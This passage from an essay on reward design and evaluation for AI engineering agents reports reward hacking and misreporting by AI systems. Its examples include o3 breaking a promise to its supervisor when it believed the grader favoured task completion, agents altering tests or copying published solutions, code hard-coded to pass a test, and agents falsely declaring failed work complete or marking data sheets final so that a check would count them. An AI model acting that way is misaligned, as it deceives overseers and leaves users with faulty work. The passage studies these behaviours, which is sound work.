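Economists see a similar problem in contracts, which never cover everything that might happen. The people drafting them make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every case takes too much effort. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to such a contract, because whoever writes either one must turn a goal into a structure that can guide behaviour, and loses part of the goal in doing so.

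Incomplete contracts between people still work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A client may hire an engineer for "the cheapest floor that meets the code" without mentioning comfort. But the engineer's design will also take into account things that aren't in the contract: tenants will complain if their screens shake, a court will compare the work with ordinary practice, and the client may not come back.

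An agent optimizing a formula accounts only for the terms in the formula, unless its training has given it others. A language model is trained on a lot of text about what clients expect, so it may well apply some unwritten norms without instructions. The comparison with contracts therefore fits a plain search program better than an agent built on a language model. Further training on a reward could strengthen or weaken that agent's unwritten norms.

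### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety research organization Apollo Research, tests whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot separate the two, because a good grader usually rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the two conflict.

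Researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, the training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. None had received safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

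| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed about the grader. The same dependence appeared in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew during training, while its preferences among users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some tests and doubtful in others.

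To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and checked that the test identified that party. It mostly did, but a model trained to please users still favored the grader in three of four tests. There is good evidence that this training run made o3 more sensitive to its grader. That evidence covers software tasks and mainly one family of models, and released products also go through safety training.

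Nobody has run the same test on an agent trained to design structures. If the result carried over, an agent rewarded by a code checker might design a comfortable floor when it believed the checker measured vibration, and a bouncy one when it believed the checker did not. An engineer who saw only the checked designs could not tell this agent from one that always designed for the tenants' comfort.

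### The limits of rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, says a reward must be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user really wants, and hold up as the model gets better at exploiting it. Most rewards have only two of these qualities. Automated tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Language models acting as judges also work at scale and can consider more of what the user wants, but a stronger model learns to fool them. Expert reviewers judge faithfully and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them to use at scale.

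Some tests did not match their tasks. The team found instructions that referred to private discussions, and tests that a solution could pass only by reproducing a typo from the original program. A correct solution would fail such a test, so training on it would discourage correct work.

Agents also took shortcuts, such as looking up the published solution or altering the tests. Most shortcuts did not help. Attempts that interfered with the grading program passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But attempts that retrieved the original solution passed 72% of the time, and a reward based only on the final code would reinforce them.

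The Qwen Team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor that reads the log of each attempt. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents passed using such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they passed legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team still concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep revising the reward.

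Rare loopholes matter because training involves so many attempts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training included more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. A loophole found in one attempt in a million would turn up about 100 times.

Telling agents not to cheat helps only partly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid shortcuts in text games, such as a file containing the answer, so that a program could record every use. Twelve models took a shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In further tests with five models, harder games usually led to more cheating. An explicit ban reduced cheating in every model but did not stop it. Games are very different from engineering, but a design brief with a tight budget and many constraints is also a hard task.

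### Cases from physical design

Few cases of reward hacking in physical design are well documented, and the best known come from older search programs. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed. Tall creatures could score well by falling over, so Sims had to rule that out. He also warned that the search would exploit any error in the simulated physics. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a search for an electronic circuit that would produce a steady oscillating signal. One resulting circuit instead picked up radio waves from a nearby computer, so it passed the test on that bench but would have failed elsewhere.

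None of this involved a language model or a building. The scarcity of examples from physical design may mean that calculated rewards are harder to exploit than software tests, or only that few people have trained agents on physical design and looked for the problem. The economical composite floors are a closer example of the omitted-feature problem, though people made the design rules and chose the steel. Hanagan observes that as stronger steels and better procedures allow smaller beams, vibration is more likely to determine the design.

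The damping ratio is the weak point in the vibration check. Nobody can calculate it for a building that does not exist yet, so the designer picks a value from guidance. In the guide's criterion, raising the ratio from 0.03 to 0.05 cuts the calculated acceleration by 40% without adding steel. Full-height partitions can justify 0.05, but Hanagan reports that engineers have misread the literature and assumed damping that does not exist. An agent rewarded for passing the check could also assume unjustified damping if it were allowed to choose the ratio.

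### Adding constraints

Adding an omitted feature to the rules solves the problem if the new rule measures what people care about. But a rule that sets a minimum frequency for a floor, though simple to check, can make the floor worse.

Suppose the rules required 3.5 hertz from the bare beam. An agent could keep the same beam and make the floor 40% lighter. The beam would sag less under dead load and the frequency would rise to 3.8 hertz, so the design would pass. But a lighter floor is easier to shake. For the same area of moving floor, the guide's formula gives an acceleration about 23% higher. Murray and colleagues reject a common belief that floors need at least 8 hertz, and consider acceleration the most reliable measure.

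A limit on acceleration would close that loophole, provided that someone other than the agent sets the damping ratio. But each added constraint protects only one feature that somebody has already thought of, so the search would then stop at the new limit and might produce a design that is too noisy or leaves too little room for pipes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a broader constraint, under which the agent must leave every unmentioned feature unchanged. In their model, any gain in reward is then a real improvement. An engineer could approximate this by starting from an accepted design and letting the agent change only the beam sizes. But beam sizes affect vibration, so someone still has to know which features to hold constant, and the list may be long.

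### Penalizing thin margins

A reward could also subtract points when a design passes a rule too narrowly. This penalty guards against errors in the loads and equations, and it discourages designs that would fail if one assumption changed. It does much less for features that have no rule. A 10% margin on the deflection limit raises the example beam's frequency only from 2.95 to 3.1 hertz, and even the Oregon firm's habit of adding 25% to early office loads would raise it only to 3.3. Reaching 5 hertz this way would require a margin of about 65%.

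A uniform penalty also puts material in the wrong places, because it requires the same margin whether or not the loads are uncertain. If the penalty varies with that uncertainty, someone has to tell the agent how uncertain the loads are. An agent that makes the estimate itself can increase its reward by reporting less uncertainty.

Margin is a means to a safe and useful building, and rewarding a means can distort behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a constructed example in which an agent can wait at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal worth far more. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can get any more reward. If waiting at the intermediate goal is rewarded even a twentieth as much as reaching the final goal, the best strategy is never to move on. The example concerns repeated decisions,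 so it applies only loosely to a single beam, but it is a reason to stop rewarding margin beyond a set amount.

### Learning the reward from experts' comparisons

Engineers who cannot write down what makes a layout good can often say which of two layouts is better. Developers can train a model to give each design a score *r* that predicts these choices. A common formula for the chance that an expert prefers design A to design B is:

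chance = 1 / (1 + e^(r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that an expert prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the experts' choices as closely as possible, and the agent then optimizes the score. This method can capture preferences that no written rule contains, so it is the most direct way to handle tacit knowledge.

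The learned score is reliable only for designs like those the experts compared. If every floor in the comparisons had a frequency above 5 hertz, all the floors would be comfortable, so the experts would probably prefer the lighter ones and the model would learn to score lighter floors higher. An agent searching for the highest score would then propose floors far lighter than any the experts saw. Developers can ask the experts to compare these new designs, but the experts would be judging drawings and could easily overlook a vibration they would notice at once in the building.

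The score will also be wrong wherever most experts make the same mistake, as with the overestimates at Ballina, unless developers pay to build and test some of the designs.

### Rubrics written by engineers

A rubric is a list of questions, such as whether the design allows for later layout changes, with points for each answer. A person or a language model scores the design against this list. A rubric lets engineers include criteria that a simulator cannot compute, and it shows which questions a design failed.

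A total score can hide a serious fault. In a rubric with ten equal questions, a floor that nobody can work on still scores 90% if everything else is right. The engineers can make some questions compulsory, as Momeni and colleagues did when they measured performance only for valid designs. The engineers would then have to decide in advance which faults no other quality can make up for.

Scoring can also reward the description of a design instead of the design itself. The Qwen Team found that judges that only read a web page's source code could be exploited with longer code. A judge that opened the page in a browser and clicked through it resisted this better. Similarly, a grader assessing a floor design could calculate the acceleration from the drawings with its own damping ratio, and give no points for a paragraph stating that the agent considered vibration. This works less well for questions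 such as whether a contractor can build a joint, where there may be no test to run.

### Revising the reward along the way

Since every reward leaves something out, a person can inspect the designs regularly and change the reward when they see a problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can produce steady improvement if the person always rewards the features that matter most at the time. The proof also requires that the agent waste no resources and change things slowly enough for the person to react. In the worst case, where the agent may ruin an omitted feature at once for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately.

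Design review in an engineering office already works somewhat like this. A senior engineer who sees the beams getting lighter can ask about vibration before anyone orders steel. But the reviewer has to notice what is missing, and an agent can produce designs far faster than a person can read them.

Feedback from finished buildings is more trustworthy but can take decades. Hanagan describes an eight-storey office building from 1974 where one floor developed a vibration problem only recently. Earlier tenants had divided their floors into separate offices, and the partition walls steadied the structure. The new tenants preferred an open layout with cubicles. A reward based on complaints would have rated that floor a success for more than 25 years.

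## Evaluation: passing the tests and satisfying an expert

Developers and buyers compare AI agents on benchmarks because they can't wait 25 years to see how an agent's floors turn out. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a grader and usually a reference solution, which shows that the task can be done. An agent's score is typically the share of tasks it passes. The score is a useful measure of its work only if the grader mostly agrees with people who know the field.

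Most of the evidence again comes from software, where automated tests usually grade the agent's work by running its code and comparing the results with the expected ones.

### What the tests leave unchecked

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a coding task by three sets of behaviour. In a well-made task, each set lies inside the next:

checked by the tests ⊆ required by the task ⊆ shown by the reference solution

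Code that passes every test can therefore still lack something the task requires. In one task, the agent had to make Navidrome, a program for streaming a music collection, keep track of the image files for each album. The task explicitly required a new database column to store their locations, but the tests checked only whether the program picked up the name of one image, cover.jpg, from a folder. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that passed these tests but never created the column, so the program had nowhere to store what it found. Older tests in the same project would have caught the mistake, but the benchmark did not run them.

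The reference solution also makes choices that the task leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. Code that words the message differently is not wrong, so a grader should not require the reference solution's choices.

Between these two cases are requirements that the task implies without stating. A brief for a canopy could contain all three:

| Unchecked feature of the reference design | Example | Must the agent provide it? |
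|---|---|---|
| Stated in the brief | A minimum headroom, which no test measures | Yes |
| Implied by the brief | Rain drains off the roof | Yes, if a competent reader would infer it |
| Left open by the brief | The columns are round | No |

### An audit of passing attempts

Yao and colleagues built a system, also called TestJack, that looks for faults in attempts that have already passed. A language-model agent splits the task into separate requirements and compares them with the tests and the submitted code. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test, which counts only if the reference solution passes it and the submitted code fails it, so anyone can check a finding by rerunning its test. A second agent infers the requirements from the task, not from the reference solution, and rejects any test for behaviour that the task does not require.

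The team audited attempts by versions of Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini on five benchmarks. Of 8,862 attempts, 4,487 had passed. The audit found that 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Broke a requirement | Success rate before and after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
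| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4%, 16.5% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the faulty attempts. On the other four benchmarks together, about 19% of the passing attempts broke a requirement. DeepSWE's tests were written by hand specifically to avoid weak ones, so careful test-writing did not solve the problem.

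A few of the faulty attempts fitted the tests suspiciously well. In a task for the library catalogue Open Library, the program had to count the notes it could not move because of a conflict. The test contained one conflict, and the agent's code always reported a count of 1. Yao and colleagues do not say whether the model intended to exploit the test.

The 34.4% is an estimate, because language models decided what each task required. A cheaper version of the audit shows how much such decisions can vary. It examines a few attempts at each task in depth, then reruns the new tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it cost about $4,000, 15% of the cost of the full audit, and caught 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected. However, of the attempts that the cheaper version rejected, the full audit had rejected only about half. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement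 mainly to unclear tasks.

They also tried writing extra tests from the task, the existing tests and the reference solution, without looking at any attempts. Those tests caught only 13.4% of the faulty attempts. Hart's lawmakers had the same difficulty with vehicles they had not imagined. Gaps in a rule are much easier to see when someone has just done something the rule should have prevented.

### Whose fault a missed requirement is

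An agent is always responsible for a requirement that the task states, however many other agents miss it. For an implicit requirement, TestJack uses the models as a panel of readers. A model "skips" the requirement if most of its passing attempts fail the new test for it. The audit then calculates:

ρ = models that skip the requirement / models with passing attempts at the task

If ρ is at most one half, at least half the models worked out the requirement without being told, so the audit counts the omission as a failure by the agents that missed it. If ρ is more than one half, the audit attributes the omission to the task and does not count it as a failure. With six models, for example, an omission counts against the faulty attempts if two models make it, but not if four do.

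One task for Textual, a toolkit for building text-based interfaces, shows why the second outcome can be fair. The task introduced a flag for whether a log window is following its newest entries, but did not define its value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution set the flag to false in an empty window with automatic scrolling off, while all 30 audited attempts set it to true. Both readings make sense, and one more sentence in the task would have made clear which was intended. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had at least one unclear requirement.

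Like the legal standard of care, the rule excuses an error that nearly everyone makes. If four of six models left out drainage for the canopy roof, TestJack would treat drainage as an ambiguity in the brief. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may recognize a requirement but skip it, because rewards based on tests give no credit for untested behaviour. Models may also misread a brief in the same way. A few experienced engineers would be better judges of what a roof obviously needs, but somebody would have to pay them to read every brief.

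### What maintainers would accept

Code that does everything a task requires may still be code that nobody wants to keep. In an open-source project, volunteers or employees called maintainers decide which changes to accept, or merge. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks taken from 12 Python projects. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed solutions to tasks from their own projects.

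They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had really merged in the past. The researchers did not tell them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so the researchers treated 68% as the best result that anyone could expect:

adjusted merge rate = share of changes accepted / 0.68

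If the maintainers would accept a model's solution to 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A user might never notice the last kind of flaw, but the next person to edit the program would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

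The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI-written changes as often as human-written ones. It also depends on only 47 human-written changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points.

The researchers do not call the gap a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and companies have released far stronger ones since.

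TestJack reports that on the same benchmark, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol broke a requirement in only 7.6% of its passing attempts. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but TestJack also doesn't count style faults that a maintainer would reject.

Later studies have looked at changes that maintainers merged, instead of repeating the blind review with newer models. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower, and nearly half of the merged fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 73.5% of the AI-written reorganizations of existing code it studied. Many introduced new warnings from an automatic code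 checker, though they often removed old ones. A maintainer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a change works, at least when the maintainer does not measure the result.

### Tests that reject good work

Graders also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

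In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that wasn't in the task description. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it used type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, a name the original programmer had happened to choose, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

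In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, a change to the mathematics program SymPy had fixed three problems, but the benchmark's task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks OpenAI found make up about 16% of all 500 tasks.

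Overly strict tests also favour models that were trained on the answers. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. In one task, the tests required an edit_only setting that the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 used information from its training that a later version of the software had added this setting. An equally capable programmer who had not read the release notes would probably have failed.

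OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 points from broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete work.

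A benchmark can thus overstate an agent's ability on some tasks and understate it on others, and the errors need not cancel. TestJack measures only overstatement. It assumes that the tests never demand more than the task requires, which OpenAI found to be false for many tasks in two of the five benchmarks. The corrected success rate of 33.2% may therefore still differ from the true rate.

Many of these faults come from reusing tests that were written for another purpose. A programmer who fixes a problem writes tests for that particular fix, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. The tests do not have to accept every other good solution. An engineering benchmark would have the same fault if it rejected a timber canopy because the reference design was steel.

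### Benchmarks for physical engineering

Benchmarks for physical design rely more on calculation. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics and electronic circuits. A task might require a controller that keeps a tank of liquid at a set temperature. Many different controllers would work, so the grader simulates the submitted one instead of comparing it with the reference design. It measures, for example, how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots. Partly successful designs earn some points, but a design must meet every performance requirement to pass.

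OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.4%. When Guo and colleagues gave o3 the grader's measurements and let it revise its designs, its pass rate reached almost 60% after ten rounds on a subset of 71 tasks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents.

Guo and colleagues sorted the errors of three models by hand. About a third of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet violated constraints that the task explicitly stated, and gaps in engineering knowledge were nearly as common. Unstated requirements were not the main problem, and a more detailed brief would not have helped when a model ignored constraints it had already been given.

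The newer *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,301 tasks involving 26 programs that engineers use for mechanical design, simulation, machining, buildings, circuits and 3D graphics. The grader opens the files the agent produced and measures them. It may check that a part has the right dimensions, that a hole goes all the way through, that a circuit is connected correctly, or that a simulation has the required loads and gives a result within tolerance.

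Seven models attempted 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6. The agents did worst on tasks that required them to pass work from one program to another in a fixed order, succeeding in 6 of 168 runs. Four of these tasks also had a version in which the agent could choose its own software and the grader checked only the final design. The agents succeeded in 13 of 28 runs of this version, compared with none of the 28 runs of the fixed version. The low score therefore partly reflects how well agents follow a prescribed workflow, and they might serve a client who cares only about the finished design better than the score suggests.

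Agents often did not notice their own errors. In 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's, the agent declared the work complete. One agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part. Anyone who relied on the agents' own reports would have accepted most of these failures.

### What the engineering graders cannot see

The EngDesign and EngiWorld graders measure a design well against the numbers in the task, but somebody chose those numbers beforehand. The tank controller task, for instance, supplies a simple mathematical model of the tank, so it leaves out the simplifying step that Gainsburg's engineers found hardest. A grader can check that an agent applied the specified load to a bracket, but not whether a real bracket would ever carry a different load.

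Some tasks in EngiWorld have the agent improve an existing design. If a design meets all the constraints, the grader can score its quality by how far it gets from the starting design to an improved reference:

quality = (starting mass − new mass) / (starting mass − reference mass)

Suppose a bracket starts at 10 kilograms and the reference weighs 8. A bracket of 8 kilograms scores 1, and one of 8.5 scores 0.75. An engineer who kept the extra half kilogram because the load data looked doubtful would lose a quarter of the points.

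Whoever builds a grader should also test it on bad designs. EngiWorld's graders accepted all 85 alternative solutions that Gao and colleagues tried, which is good evidence that they do not require the reference design. They also rejected all 42 defective submissions, but these were either empty or contained a report without the files it described. The result therefore does not show whether the graders would reject a complete, plausible design with a serious fault.

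Schweidtmann ran that harder test on the agent-designed ammonia plant, planting one fault at a time. The first 19 faults were written with knowledge of the checking rules, and the checks found them all. A separate agent session that could not see the rules wrote 12 more. The checks identified 4 of those. For another 5 they reported only that something had changed or was out of date, and for the remaining 3 they reported nothing.

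The missed faults were fairly obvious. One was a relief valve, meant to open before a vessel bursts, that was set to open above the vessel's design pressure. Another was the choice of plain carbon steel for a drum at −33 °C, where such steel can become brittle. Twelve faults are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, but the rate was clearly lower than 19 out of 19. If a grader's author also writes the faults that test it, the results show that the rules work but reveal little about what they leave out.

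In the unmodified plant, for example, two files gave the heat duty of the main furnace as 68,616 kilowatts and a third gave 69,829, because the flowsheet had changed after the other files were written. No rule compared the figures, so the checks reported no error. A new rule could easily compare them, but "consistent is not correct," as Schweidtmann puts it, and matching figures could both still be wrong.

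Reviewer agents found faults that the rules had missed. In one case, the design agents had used heat-transfer values for gases near atmospheric pressure in a part of the plant that runs at about 150 times that pressure. A reviewer also caught an agent that had marked equipment data sheets as final so that an automatic check would count them. This is a small case of reward hacking in physical design, although it happened during a project check rather than in training. The reviewers used the same model as the designers, so they may have shared other mistakes that nobody has found.

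### The cost and noise of expert review

A human expert can notice a fault that nobody wrote a rule for, but expert review takes time. Just to check the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. On the three benchmarks with cost figures, TestJack's full audit cost roughly $9 per passing attempt, far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

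Agents finished the engineering stage of the ammonia plant in about 27 hours, but no one has independently reviewed it yet. Schweidtmann expects the cost of first drafts to fall much faster than the cost of checking them. If an engineer has 30 hours a week for reviews and a careful review takes 10, they can check three designs a week, however many the agents produce.

Experts also disagree. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the human reviewers marked 34.1% of tasks as broken, compared with 27.4% in the agent-assisted review.

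Knowing who did the work can also affect the verdict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about code that had passed its automated checks. For a routine change that adds tests, 79.5% would probably accept a person's work without further explanation, but only 61.5% would accept an AI's. The gap was largest for changes that reorganize code without altering what it does. Experienced reviewers showed the same preference as beginners. This preference may be fair, since TestJack found that many passing attempts are faulty. But a company that compares agents with engineers should hide who wrote the code, as the researchers did in the maintainers' study.

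Adding reviewers reduces random error, though not by much. If each reviewer misjudges 30% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority of three reviewers would be wrong in about 22% of cases, and the majority of five in about 16%. Using five times as many reviewers would therefore roughly halve the errors. Extra opinions help even less if the reviewers share a mistaken idea, as most entrants in the Ballina footing exercise probably did.

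The same money may be better spent on conversations between the agent and an expert, like the three rounds of questions about the floating wind turbine foundation. None of the benchmarks in this section includes such an exchange. It would show whether an agent can explain its choices, which an engineer who seals the design will need to know.

A company could also have experts examine a sample of an agent's designs, turn each fault into a new check, and run that check on all the other designs. This is TestJack's cheaper method with people in place of the auditing agent. It would suit a company choosing an agent or deciding how much to trust one. It would not be enough to approve a particular building, because the engineer who seals the drawings is responsible for that building, not for the sample's average. Even GKN's agent, with its 10 correct runs, needs an engineer's review.

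### Keeping the judgment that review needs

Reviewers developed their judgment partly by doing the work that agents are now taking over. Barner learned about bracing and roof weights because he was doing the calculations himself. If an agent had done them, nobody would have had a reason to teach him.

The structural engineer David Prevatt fears that this will happen across the profession. In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (2026), he argues that judgment comes from following a problem from the first design through construction and seeing how the structure performs over the years. When a firm divides the work into small tasks and automates or outsources them, it still gets the drawings and calculations, but its junior engineers learn less. The firm's results may look fine for years because senior engineers trained the old way are still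 checking them.

Prevatt blames AI only in part, because it continues an older trend. For decades, codes, software and worries about liability have given engineers reasons to show that they followed the correct procedure. Some senior engineers compare AI with the slide rule and the calculator, which the profession absorbed.

The argument is plausible, but Prevatt offers no measurements of whether engineers who use AI are worse at judging designs. The article's main example predates AI. After a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers identified practical ways to make houses more resistant to extreme winds. Model codes for houses still do not systematically include them, and builders still build houses with similar weaknesses. This shows that a profession can fail to use what it knows, but not that automation makes people forget it.

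Routine work was also never a complete education, because safety factors hide most mistakes from the engineers who make them. Engineers could spend some of the hours that agents save on activities that teach more, such as visiting sites, measuring how finished floors vibrate, or investigating failures. But firms may not use the time that way, given the low fees that Cousins describes.

Schweidtmann, who shares Prevatt's concern, suggests having junior engineers review and challenge the agents' designs. Planting faults in those designs could make this good practice. A junior engineer who missed the badly set relief valve would find out the same afternoon, much sooner than in a real plant. Schweidtmann has not tested the idea, and a firm would need experienced engineers to invent realistic faults and explain why they matter. The firm would have to start before those engineers leave, whereas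 Ford waited until many of its own had gone.
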